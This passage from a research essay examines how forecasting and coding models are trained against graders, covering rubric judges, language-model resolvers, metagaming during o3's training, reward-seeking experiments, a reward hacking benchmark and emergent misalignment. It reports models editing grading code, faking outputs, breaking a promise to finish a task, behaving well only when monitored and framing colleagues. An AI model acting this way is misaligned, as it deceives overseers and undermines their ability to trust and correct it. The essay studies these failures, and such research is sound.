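Chai and colleagues' own evidence is harder to interpret. They examined 150 attempts at 30 live Polymarket questions and marked errors such as overstated evidence and unsupported changes in probability. Attempts with these errors were correct about as often as attempts without them. Chai and colleagues conclude that bad reasoning can't be detected from outcomes. But the result could also mean that the marked errors have little effect on accuracy, which would weaken the case for a method that penalizes them. Thirty questions are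 too few to tell which explanation is right.

Their remedy is to score the reasoning instead of the outcome. The agent works in segments, each ending with a written summary of its evidence and current probabilities. A language model, GLM-5.2, grades every segment on 15 criteria covering the search, the evidence, the inferences, the probabilities and the accuracy of the summary. The reward is the average grade, between 0 and 1, or −1 if the segment contains a serious fault such as an invented fact. GLM-5.2 has no access to the ruling, so training doesn't have to wait for one.

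The best resulting model scored 0.147 on 126 Polymarket questions, where lower is better, compared with 0.162 before the rubric training and 0.134 for the market. On ForecastBench, a separate test of 229 settled questions, the same training improved its score from 0.192 to 0.151. The Polymarket gain could easily be chance, but the larger gain on ForecastBench is stronger evidence that the training helped. The rubric isn't reliable by itself. When the researchers applied it to whole attempts without the segments, one training algorithm improved the model and the other made its Polymarket forecasts worse. They also didn't train a comparison model on outcomes with the same setup, so the results can't show that rubric rewards work better than outcome rewards.

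Chai and colleagues prove that a calibrated rubric, which scores each segment by how much it changes the expected final reward, gives the same average training update as the final reward, with less noise. Grades for good research habits aren't guaranteed to be calibrated. Even if they were, a rubric would pull the model toward 0.54 in the cool-station example, as the Brier score does, if the final reward came from rulings. To discourage a shortcut that works, the rubric has to depart from calibration, which means trusting the judge's idea of good reasoning over the record.

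The judge then becomes a new grader for the model to exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

score = true quality + the judge's biases + noise.

Training raises a model's score, but it can do so by exploiting the grader's biases while the true quality of the work stays flat or falls. These biases include a preference for long answers and for flattery. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models fooled the judge with wordy evaluations of their own answers. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), models can learn to meet a rubric's literal criteria while the overall quality of their work declines.

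*Rubric Dropout* (2026) detects this by having a second, stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 training steps. The warning sign is a rise in the training judge's scores while the stronger judge's scores fall. A training judge that consistently scores too high is harmless, because it raises the whole curve. The method also drops a random selection of the criteria at every step to make the rubric harder to game.

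Chai and colleagues' models wrote 14% to 24% more after rubric training, which could reflect more thorough work or a judge that favors length. Their forecasts also improved when scored against real outcomes, so the models weren't only learning to write what the judge scores highly. Forecasting allows this check because its questions eventually settle, but essays graded with a rubric have no comparable test.

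### When a language model makes the ruling

Training needs thousands of answers, and checking them by hand is slow. An expert working for Bosse and colleagues took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with AI help. At that rate, 10,000 questions would take more than 2,000 hours, so developers increasingly let language models write the questions and decide the answers. A forecaster trained on those answers learns to predict what the model that decides them will conclude.

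Bosse and colleagues measured how often such a resolver is wrong. Three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro researched each of the 1,499 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 stepped in when they disagreed. The human expert checked a random 100 and found two wrong answers and two questions that the system should have thrown out. The researchers estimated the error rate at 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. An older pipeline in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) also had an error rate below 5% in its creators' tests.

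Weaker resolvers make many more mistakes. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), three inexpensive models read the same search results and answered 1,189 settled Kalshi questions. Their confidence-weighted vote was right 83.4% of the time, with accuracy of 93% on sports, 70% on climate and weather, and 58% on companies. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports 89.3% accuracy for GPT-4o on Polymarket questions, compared with 98.2% for the answers people propose to UMA. It lists questions about the order of events, or about how often someone said a word, as especially difficult.

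If errors were random, their effect on a forecaster would be simple. With an error rate e, an event with probability p gets a Yes ruling with probability

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e.

For an event that is 99% certain, this is 94% if e is 0.05 and 83% if e is 0.166, the rate for Kota's best system. The forecaster would learn to sound less sure than it should, but it wouldn't learn anything false about particular subjects.

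Real errors, however, follow patterns that a forecaster can learn. Bosse and colleagues found that their Gemini agents had trouble with databases that require filling in a search form, and tended to treat a lack of search results as proof that nothing had happened. This led the agents to give the wrong answer to a question about additions to a US sanctions list. Suppose an obscure regulatory event has a 40% chance of happening, and the resolver misses half of the cases in which it does. The chance of a Yes ruling is then 20%, and an honest forecast of 40% raises the expected penalty by 0.04 per question. Training would teach the forecaster to give such events half their true probability.

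Asking several models doesn't remove errors that they share. When DeepSeek was wrong in Kota's test, Llama was wrong too 77% of the time. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to 76%, because some models dropped right answers for wrong ones that other models gave confidently. Asking one model repeatedly doesn't remove its errors either. In Wen and colleagues' test on disputed Polymarket markets, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer in all three runs for 96% of the markets, but its answer differed from UMA's ruling in 12%.

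Developers can keep only the questions on which the resolvers agree. When Kota's three models were unanimous and highly confident, they were right 97.9% of the time, but this happened on only 47% of the questions. A training set built this way has fewer wrong answers and probably a larger share of sports questions. It also has fewer questions with obscure facts or unclear rules, so a forecaster gets less practice on them.

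Writing the questions raises a similar selection problem. Bosse and colleagues' system drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts, and other agents rejected all but 1,499 as ambiguous, uninteresting, duplicated or hard to check. Such strict filtering may be worthwhile, since *Curating the Future* reports that training on unfiltered questions a model had written from the news made forecasts worse, while training on a carefully filtered set improved them.

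A resolver could also favour forecasters that resemble it. In Bosse and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro did most of the resolving and also had the best forecasting score. Suppose 2% of the rulings were wrong, and Gemini shared the resolver's misreading of those questions. If it gave the recorded answers an 80% chance and a rival gave them 20%, Gemini would score 0.04 on those questions and the rival 0.64. Averaged over the whole set, that is a difference of 0.012, most of Gemini's 0.015 lead over GPT-5. This is an extreme case, and GPT-5 comfortably beat two older Gemini models under the same resolver, so any favouritism was probably small. In training, though, even a small advantage would be part of the reward on every pass.

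## Do language models already reason about their graders?

A model trained on rulings can learn a grader's habits, such as relying on a weather station that runs cool, without reasoning about the grader. A model that does reason about graders could also work out what an unfamiliar grader is likely to reward.

Researchers have looked for reasoning about graders in coding tasks and in alignment tests, which tempt a model to lie, cheat or evade oversight. None of the experiments in this section used a forecasting question or a settlement source. They show that models can try to satisfy a grader and when they tend to do so, but we can only guess whether forecasting agents would treat a climate report or a UMA vote the same way.

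### What counts as metagaming?

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on OpenAI's alignment research blog, defines metagaming in language models as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story the task presents. The term comes from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. For example, a player might have a character search a wall because the person running the game paused before describing it.

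One test gives the model an impossible software task and checks whether it falsely reports success. The model's reasoning sometimes included speculation about whether hidden tests would run on its answer and detect how it had got around the requirements. This counts as metagaming even if no hidden tests exist, because the definition doesn't require the speculation to be correct.

A model can also metagame without deciding whether it is in a test. If it obeys a user only because a monitor might catch it disobeying, it is metagaming, whether in training, testing or ordinary use.

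The definition excludes cases where the task itself supplies all the information about feedback, so a forecaster that reads the resolution rules in its prompt isn't metagaming. The trained model wasn't metagaming when it identified that Trump had to attend a meeting in person, because the question stated that requirement. It would have been metagaming if it had considered whether a language model would decide the answer, and whether that model would overlook an obscure document.

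### A rise during o3's training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied several checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The checkpoints were copies of the model saved at different points during reinforcement learning meant to make it more capable, before any safety training. A second language model read o3's reasoning and flagged metagaming.

Metagaming increased over this period in both alignment tests and hard engineering tasks. Explicit awareness of being in an alignment test, a narrower category, rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on the alignment tests, although this part of training included no such tests. It stayed at zero on the engineering tasks, so the increase didn't come from the model labeling every task an alignment test. OpenAI has also seen metagaming increase in more recent training runs.

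The rise may have happened because the model was writing more. If every thousand words of reasoning had a 5% chance of mentioning a grader, going from 2,000 words to 4,000 would raise the share of answers with a mention from about 10% to 19%, with no change in the rate per word. But length can't explain the rise in a test that gives the model an incentive to falsify records, where the share of answers with metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant.

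Another test suggests that the reasoning depends on what the model stands to gain. The prompt said that the model was in an evaluation and that a score *above* a threshold would stop its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. During training, the model reasoned increasingly about being evaluated. The researchers found no such increase when they changed the prompt so that a score *below* the threshold would stop deployment. The changed prompt still mentioned an evaluation but no longer gave the model a reason to do badly.

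More reasoning about graders did not consistently lead to worse behavior. In one of the alignment tests, misbehavior was common throughout training, and its rate at the end was close to its rate at the start. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training tasks.

The measurements required a lot of manual reading to recognize what the model was talking about. Late in training, the model used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever it thought was judging it, and it mentioned "Redwood", an AI safety organization, more often than "OpenAI". A search for the word "grader" would have missed much of this.

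### After alignment training, and in ordinary use

The version of o3 that OpenAI released had also gone through alignment training. After that training, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on the impossible coding task. On the test with the deployment threshold, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misbehavior rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

The results look much better on the record-falsification test, where metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehavior from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to be honest for the right reasons, or it may have learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. Both would produce the same percentages, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on telling the two apart.

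Confirmed metagaming was very rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's recent internal traffic on Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two rates aren't comparable, because they come from different models and one counts conversations while the other counts replies. Both are probably too low, since reviewers could confirm only cases that an automatic filter had flagged, and the filter had access only to written reasoning.

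Even if the filter missed 99 out of 100 cases, the Codex rate would be about 1%, far below the 58.3% for released o3 on the impossible task. Most everyday requests give a model little reason to think about a grader, but in many of the tests it encounters one. Forecasting benchmarks may be closer to the tests in this respect, because their questions have definite answers and their prompts often state how the forecast will be scored.

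### Can a transcript reveal a motive?

Critics of the metagaming research object that the line between inside and outside the task depends only on what the prompt's writer had in mind. Two people might send a model the same request for a program. One thinks the model should not consider grading, while the other plans to test the program and wants the model to think hard about what a good answer has to do. The model can only tell which person it is dealing with by reasoning about who wrote the prompt and why, which already counts as metagaming. It therefore has no way to check whether it is avoiding metagaming.

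A published transcript from a test of whether models understand their own situation illustrates the problem. The question is whether a piece of text is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". A benchmark question might come from the model's developers or from anyone else, so the right answer depends on what the test's author meant, which a careful person would also try to work out.

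Thinking about how someone will check the work is often part of doing it well. A programmer who expects hidden tests has a good reason to write code that handles unusual inputs. The transcripts are also long and hard to follow. A model may decide that it is in a test, then that it isn't, then that someone may be watching anyway, so readers can find evidence of either scheming or confusion, depending on which they expect.

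Schoen and Nitishinskaya concede much of this in their post. They call metagaming "convergently useful reasoning", meaning that many kinds of training are likely to encourage it because it helps with many kinds of tasks, and they write that it "does not in itself cause harm". They present the transcript about developer oversight as one of several in which it is unclear from the model's reasoning why it acted as it did. They found no case of the model adopting an openly villainous character. They worry that a model may behave well only because it believes someone is monitoring it, and behave badly when it believes nobody is.

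The critics have the stronger argument about the boundary, so a figure such as 58.3% is not very informative on its own. The increase during training is harder to dismiss, because the boundary was just as arbitrary at the start of training as at the end, and the model was facing the same tests. But this kind of reasoning is useful, so an increase in it doesn't necessarily mean that the model's motives got worse. To find out whether beliefs about a grader drive a model's actions, researchers have to change the beliefs and see whether the actions change too.

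### Changing what a model believes

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), a team from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, did this with o3 checkpoints and several other models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker is normally hard to spot because, if the grader rewards what the developers want, it behaves the same way as a model that serves the developers. It is just as hard to tell whether a forecaster is predicting an event or the ruling on it when the source used for the ruling is accurate.

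The experiment creates a disagreement:

1. The researchers pick a harmless choice of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. A language model writes thousands of fake documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. Half of them describe a grader that rewards single quotes, and the other half describe users who prefer double quotes.
3. The researchers train one copy of the model on these documents. They train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
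4. Both copies get the same programming tasks, with no mention of anyone's preferences, and the researchers count how often each one uses single quotes.

If the first copy uses single quotes more than the second, the grader has more influence than the users. The documents describe only what people and graders want and never show a model acting on those preferences, because a model could imitate such examples.

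The documents have to include an opposing party. In early trials, the researchers implanted one party's preference at a time, and models inferred that the other parties probably shared it. A model could then follow the grader's preference because it wanted to please users.

A little algebra shows what the comparison measures. Højmark and colleagues work with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, because a percentage near 0 or 100 has little room to move. Let b be a model's natural leaning toward single quotes, g the pull of the grader's preference and d the pull of the opposing party's, all in log-odds. If the pulls simply add up, the two copies have log-odds of

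b + g − d and b − g + d,

and the difference between them is 2(g − d). The natural leaning b drops out, so a model that likes single quotes anyway doesn't look like a reward-seeker. But a difference of zero is ambiguous, because the model might ignore both parties or weigh them equally.

To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then tried to identify which was which. This mostly worked, but the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader in three of four tests.

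The results for the o3 checkpoints are averages over three style choices and 14 coding tests. The grader's advantage over each of the opposing parties grew during training. These were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. The growth was clear in the average but not in every test. In one set of ordinary programming exercises, the estimated probability that the grader's advantage over users had grown was only 66%.

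### The broken promise

Using the wrong quotation marks harms nobody, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with a test of honesty. In it, a model needs special access to finish a coding task. Its supervisor grants the access only if the model promises never to use a certain tool, but the task requires that tool. The model can break the promise or admit that it can't finish.

One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who insist on honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

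| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one.

The late checkpoint already broke promises at close to the 87% rate before it had read any of the documents, so the documents weren't the cause. The belief that the grader rewards honesty did change its behavior. With that belief, the model kept its promise 91% of the time, even though the same documents stated that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A model that is ready to follow the grader can therefore behave honestly too, for as long as the grader rewards honesty.

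In the record-falsification test, the late checkpoint was again much more sensitive than the early one to what it predicted the grader would reward.

A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts by one trained copy. When the researchers repeated one of the style experiments five times on a smaller model, the results differed by no more than about six points. The repeats shared most of their documents, so fully independent runs would vary more, but probably not by enough to turn a 16-point gap into a 78-point one.

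A more serious worry is that the late checkpoint may just be better at remembering the documents. In the style experiments, later checkpoints mentioned the implanted preferences more often. Højmark and colleagues therefore looked only at answers that recalled the preferences correctly, and the grader's advantage still grew. But on the ten tests added to their original four, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers, so the check uses few cases, and it covers only coding style, not the promise.

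It is also unclear how often the model knowingly overruled its developers. When asked directly, it could usually say what both they and the grader wanted. While writing code, though, it hardly ever mentioned anyone's preferences but the grader's, so it may often have followed the grader because it did not think of anyone else's. The promise test provides at least one clearer case, in a transcript the researchers chose as an illustration. The late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that its answers are usually graded on finishing the task, and broke the promise.

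All of these results come from a single training run, on checkpoints that had no safety training. The released o3 falsified records far less often than the late checkpoint did, so the 87% isn't a prediction about any product. The training on fake documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways, and the researchers didn't compare the models broadly before and after it.

Models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests provide some independent support. On short Python tasks, the grader's average advantage was 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the figures were 2 and 15. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the training seems to have made them more responsive to graders' preferences in general.

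### GPT-5.5 and the suspicion of a test

GPT-5.5 is a newer OpenAI model that, unlike the o3 checkpoints, has had safety training. Højmark and colleagues gave it only a simpler test. They stated in the prompt that the grader preferred one coding style and another party preferred the opposite, then swapped the preferences and measured how much the model's style changed.

The result depended on where the statement appeared. GPT-5.5 moved clearly toward the grader when the statement was in the developer's instructions. When it was in the user's message, the average shift was 17 percentage points if the grader was pitted against users and 5 if it was pitted against OpenAI's leadership.

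These averages combine two conditions with opposite results. Half the trials included a one-line label that tends to make models think about the purpose of a task. Without the label, GPT-5.5 moved toward the grader by 40 points against users and by 19 against leadership. With the label, it moved away from the grader by 5 and 9 points, respectively.

GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote that the grader's stated preference looked like a trap, and then chose the style that users were said to want. It may have been loyal to users, or it may have ignored the grader in the prompt because it thought the real grader would reward loyalty, in which case it was still trying to score well. Its behavior would be the same either way. So GPT-5.5 can respond to a grader's stated preferences, but the experiment doesn't show how reward-seeking it is or whether it is more reward-seeking than o3.

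The prompt method also gave a result for o3 that was the opposite of what the fake documents had shown. When the preferences were in the system or developer instructions, the early checkpoint favored the grader more strongly than the late one. Højmark and colleagues think the late checkpoint was more often sidetracked by reasoning about the test. They also found that it was worse at following instructions in general, which would weaken its response to anything in a prompt.

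Both explanations are plausible, but they are also convenient for the researchers, who expected reward-seeking to rise during training and prefer the method that found it did. They acknowledge that the results from prompts fit either interpretation. The models trained to cheat are a better reason to trust the document method, because Redwood Research had trained them separately and the method found a large change in them, as expected.

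The fake documents avoid alerting the model through the prompt, but a model could in principle notice that a belief had been implanted. The researchers scanned about 80,000 answers for signs that a model suspected this. They confirmed one case, from a model trained to cheat, and none from the o3 checkpoints. The scan could detect only suspicions that a model had written down.

Models may reason about their graders without writing it down. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints wrote about satisfying a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy one in 39% to 42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts the model acted to satisfy a grader without writing about doing so. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes,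 even though the prompts didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

### Shortcuts when an honest solution exists

Reasoning about the grader matters most when it leads a model to cheat on a task it could have done honestly. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often this happens by giving models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each job can be done properly, but the workspace also contains shortcuts like those in many real tests. A model might read grading data it wasn't meant to use, change the code that measures its performance, or make up the output of a step it skipped.

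Thaman scored correctness and cheating separately, so a run could count as both correct and an exploit. Across 13 models, the share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% to 13.9%. The table shows six of these models and their results on harder versions of the same tasks.

| Model | Standard jobs | Harder jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
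| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The most informative comparison is between the two DeepSeek models, which share an architecture and initial training. R1-Zero was then trained by reinforcement learning alone, while V3 learned mainly from examples. R1-Zero exploited the tests about 23 times as often as V3. This is good evidence that the later training matters, though reinforcement learning is not the only difference between the models.

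The harder jobs offered the same shortcuts but took more work to complete honestly, with a median of 23 tool calls in successful honest runs, compared with 12 on the easier jobs. All 13 models cheated more on the harder jobs. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be conclusive individually, but a 0% cheating rate on easy jobs doesn't guarantee the same rate on harder ones.

Models also cheated more in long chains of jobs, with a sharp rise once a chain reached five steps. Thaman attributes the rise to the grader's use of hidden data, which makes the fifth step the first one whose result the model can't check for itself. A forecaster always has this problem, because it can't check its answer until the question settles.

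These figures measure actions, and a model can find an answer file by accident without thinking about a grader. Among the models that reveal their reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, which often presented the shortcut as a sensible way to save time. A monitor that only reads reasoning would miss the other 28%. The benchmark's detector may miss some exploits too. Thaman checked 50 unflagged runs by hand and found no exploits, but with a sample that small, the miss rate could still be as high as about 6%.

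Simple changes to the workspace prevented most of the cheating. Thaman restricted which files the models could open, protected the grading code, varied the intermediate results and checked that the models had done each step. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative drop of 87.7%. The share of correct runs barely changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. The published rates for the 13 models average 4.6%, so it is unclear how the 6.5% was calculated. Starting from 4.6%, the drop would still be about 83%.

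All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models don't necessarily behave better. Højmark and colleagues report that METR, an evaluation organization, detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, than in any other public model it had tested on the same setup.

Locking the workspace makes cheating harder without changing the model's goals. It works because models can do their tasks without the answer files or the grading code. Developers of forecasting agents could similarly block leaked answers, although Thaman's benchmark doesn't test leaks through web searches because its models had no internet access. But a forecaster needs the resolution rules and the named source to understand the question, so developers can't withhold them. To find out how much a forecast depends on them, developers would have to change the source and see whether the forecast changes.

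## When is predicting the ruling a skill, and when is it a fault?

An agent that changes its forecast when developers change the source may be doing exactly what they asked. A question that names a source and sets out rules is about the ruling, so a good answer depends on both the source and the rules. Whether predicting the ruling is a strength or a weakness depends on what the forecast is for.

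### The question as asked

A client who asks whether a contract is enforceable wants to know what a court would do with it, so a lawyer who explains what would be fair but overlooks a filing deadline has given bad advice. Forecasters are in the same position when a question comes with rules. In the invented city with a 70% chance of reaching 88°F, a forecaster who ignores the rules would answer 70% on a hundred such days, but only about 54 of them would be ruled Yes, so the forecasts would be poorly calibrated even if the meteorology was right.

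Reading the rules differs from predicting the people who apply them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer decides. As *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains, Hart accepted that judges have some discretion but thought they have less than that scorer. The people who resolve most forecasting questions also have much less, so someone who knows the facts and reads the rules carefully will get the ruling right without studying who makes it. The Polymarket contract on a call between Trump and Xi came much closer to scorer's discretion, because its price followed one large voter and then a note from the platform.

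No set of rules covers every case. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on prediction markets, describes a contract on whether the United States would invade Venezuela. In January 2026, US forces bombed the country and captured its president. Polymarket ruled No because its rules defined an invasion as an offensive intended to establish control over territory. A forecaster who foresaw the raid still needed to know that definition to predict the ruling.

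### What informed trading makes accurate

Some economists welcome almost any informed trader, because each one brings the price closer to the truth. In *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading*, Roytburg (2026) quotes Robin Hanson on insiders: "You want them trading." In *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, Macey and Enriques (2026) argue that a prediction market's main product is the information in its prices, so traders who obtained their information lawfully should be free to trade.

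A small minority does seem to supply most of that information. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) cites a study of Polymarket's whole trading history, in which about 54,000 of 1.72 million accounts (3.14%) were responsible for most of the movement of prices toward the right answer. Most of them may have used only public information, since the study flagged just 1,950 accounts as possibly trading on non-public information.

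A trader who knows how a weather station rounds its readings makes the price a better prediction of the ruling. By this argument, that trader should be as welcome as one who understands cold fronts, but when the ruling and the event differ, the same correction makes the price a worse guide to the event. In the Strategy dispute, the fall from about 80 cents to below 1 cent made the price an excellent predictor of the ruling, but anyone who took the final price as the chance that Strategy had sold bitcoin in May would have been almost certain of something false.

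Informed trading can also make a price more accurate without any understanding that would help predict the next event. Twelve hours before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize was announced, a large bet moved María Corina Machado's price from 4% to 73%. According to an interview that Astral Codex Ten finds plausible, the trader had found a draft of the announcement in a nonpublic part of the Nobel website. If so, the bet made the price much more accurate about both the event and the ruling, but the trader had learned nothing about how the committee chooses winners.

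Hanson accepts that accuracy has to be weighed against other interests. Roytburg's article describes a US soldier who helped plan the Venezuelan raid and allegedly used classified intelligence to turn a $33,000 bet on it into about $400,000. Hanson doesn't dispute that such a bet is a risk to the operation, and he favors a compromise between secrecy and disclosure. *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2007) discusses a similar trade-off inside companies. Limits on insider trading may encourage people to invest, but may also discourage companies from trying new ways to gather information, including prediction markets.

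### When no source will settle the question

Developers train forecasting models on settled questions because those have answers to score against. But users often have questions that no official source will ever settle, such as how hot a building site will get when the nearest weather station is miles away. Learning the quirks of the Central Park thermometer doesn't help a model answer those questions. Højmark and colleagues make a similar point about reward-seeking models, which have no clear basis for choosing how to act when there is no grader.

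A training score can't reveal this weakness, since every training question has a source. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a more general version of the problem, in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by carrying out complicated sequences of actions. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each sequence, and people pick the sequences whose predicted video looks good. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look fine, but the part of the system that predicted it correctly must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

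Christiano and colleagues want to train an additional part, the "reporter", to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They compare two reporters that training might produce:

- The *direct translator* converts the prediction model's own picture of the situation into an answer.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, and gives that answer.

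As long as people can tell what happened, both reporters give the same answers and get the same training score. But when the tampering is too sophisticated for people to notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

A forecaster can likewise succeed by estimating the event and then applying the rules, or by learning to predict the record directly. Both methods earn the same reward while the record is accurate. If the record contains predictable mistakes, the reward favors predicting the record, just as mistakes by human labelers favor the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because their two reporters get the same training score even when every label is correct.

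Developers of forecasting systems can't easily ignore a resolver's habitual mistakes, because a forecaster that makes the same mistakes can outscore one that is right about the event.

Better labels are only a partial fix in the vault example. Someone could catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer by deliberately tampering with the camera and labeling the result truthfully. But a reporter could learn to imitate a better-informed viewer and still miss tampering that no human understands. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another idea, rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict. A reporter could earn that reward by picking at random among the stories that fit the video.

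Christiano and colleagues are also dissatisfied with adding more cameras, because they want a method that works in the worst case and a capable enough system might find a way around every camera. A weather forecaster with no access to the thermometers is a far easier case, so a second thermometer would help much more there than a second camera would in the vault. The cases also differ because the diamond's owner never wants the human simulator's answer, whereas someone with money on a contract does want to know the ruling.

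Experiments with simple games show that language models can raise a visible score without doing what it was meant to measure. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted small grid games in which the visible score an agent receives can differ from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. In one game, the agent earns points for tomatoes that appear watered, but it can also step on a square that makes them all appear watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the visible score and 3.41 on the hidden one. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible scores of games like these, the visible scores rose but the hidden scores didn't improve.

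However, the models hadn't been told what the games were for. In a boat-racing game, telling one version of Qwen3-235B to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. The version trained to reason at length scored 48.42 without that instruction. So an unclear request can account for part of what looks like gaming, and that part is easy to fix. Whoever writes a forecasting question can specify whether to predict the event or the ruling.

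### Does a learned shortcut spread?

A model trained to exploit its grader might start to misbehave in unrelated situations, which is a more serious concern than an odd habit confined to one task.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an Anthropic study (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) in which models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety research. The team also tried a remedy called inoculation prompting, which here meant adding a line to the training prompt that described the cheating as acceptable. The models still cheated, but the broader misbehavior didn't follow.

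Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so it could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. They measured misbehavior in other situations, including one where the model could frame a colleague to expand its influence. On a combined misbehavior scale from 0 to 1, the five cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with a prompt that called reward hacking acceptable also learned to cheat, but scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat.

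Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model permission to reward hack in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. But after the same coding training, its scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, which was worse than with no permission. So developers can't rely on a model's statements about a shortcut to predict how learning the shortcut will affect it.

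Learning to cheat doesn't always lead to other misbehavior. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained several open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models learned to cheat fairly reliably, but the effect on their other behavior varied a lot. One small model framed a colleague in 65% of trials, while GPT-OSS-120B hardly changed when it learned to cheat from hints in its prompt. Giving models permission to cheat didn't clearly reduce other misbehavior. The prompt that asked them to cheat had the highest average rate of misbehavior, but Golechha and colleagues say the results are too noisy to support much of a conclusion.

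Permission can also hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code for users who said they wanted it for educational purposes. Earlier research had found no broader misbehavior after this training, but they found a significant amount when the test prompts included cues from the training, such as a statement that the task was educational. In their inoculation experiments, a prompt similar in form to the original could trigger misbehavior even if it meant the opposite. Training on the model's own outputs, or on examples that included reasoning, reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

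A user can also trigger misaligned answers by retyping the permission line. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained models on harmful advice and other bad examples, each labeled with a sentence describing the bad behavior. When they typed that sentence into the finished models, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned in the settings that could show an effect. Replacing the sentence with an invented token that users can't type reduced the rate to 8% or less.

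In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models cheated almost every time when the training prompt encouraged it, and almost never once the researchers removed the encouragement. This is reassuring for ordinary use, but the models can still cheat if someone restores the original prompt.

### Is reading the rules a shortcut of this kind?

Training an agent to read the rules closely probably won't make it misbehave elsewhere. Jose and Stastny suggest that misbehavior spreads because models have already learned, from ordinary text, to associate reward hacking with bad character. Careful reading doesn't have that association. An agent that notices that a Mount Rushmore contract requires only an executive order is doing what people praise in a good lawyer. Jose and Stastny's experiment also supports this view, since the same cheating did less damage when the prompt made it legitimate.

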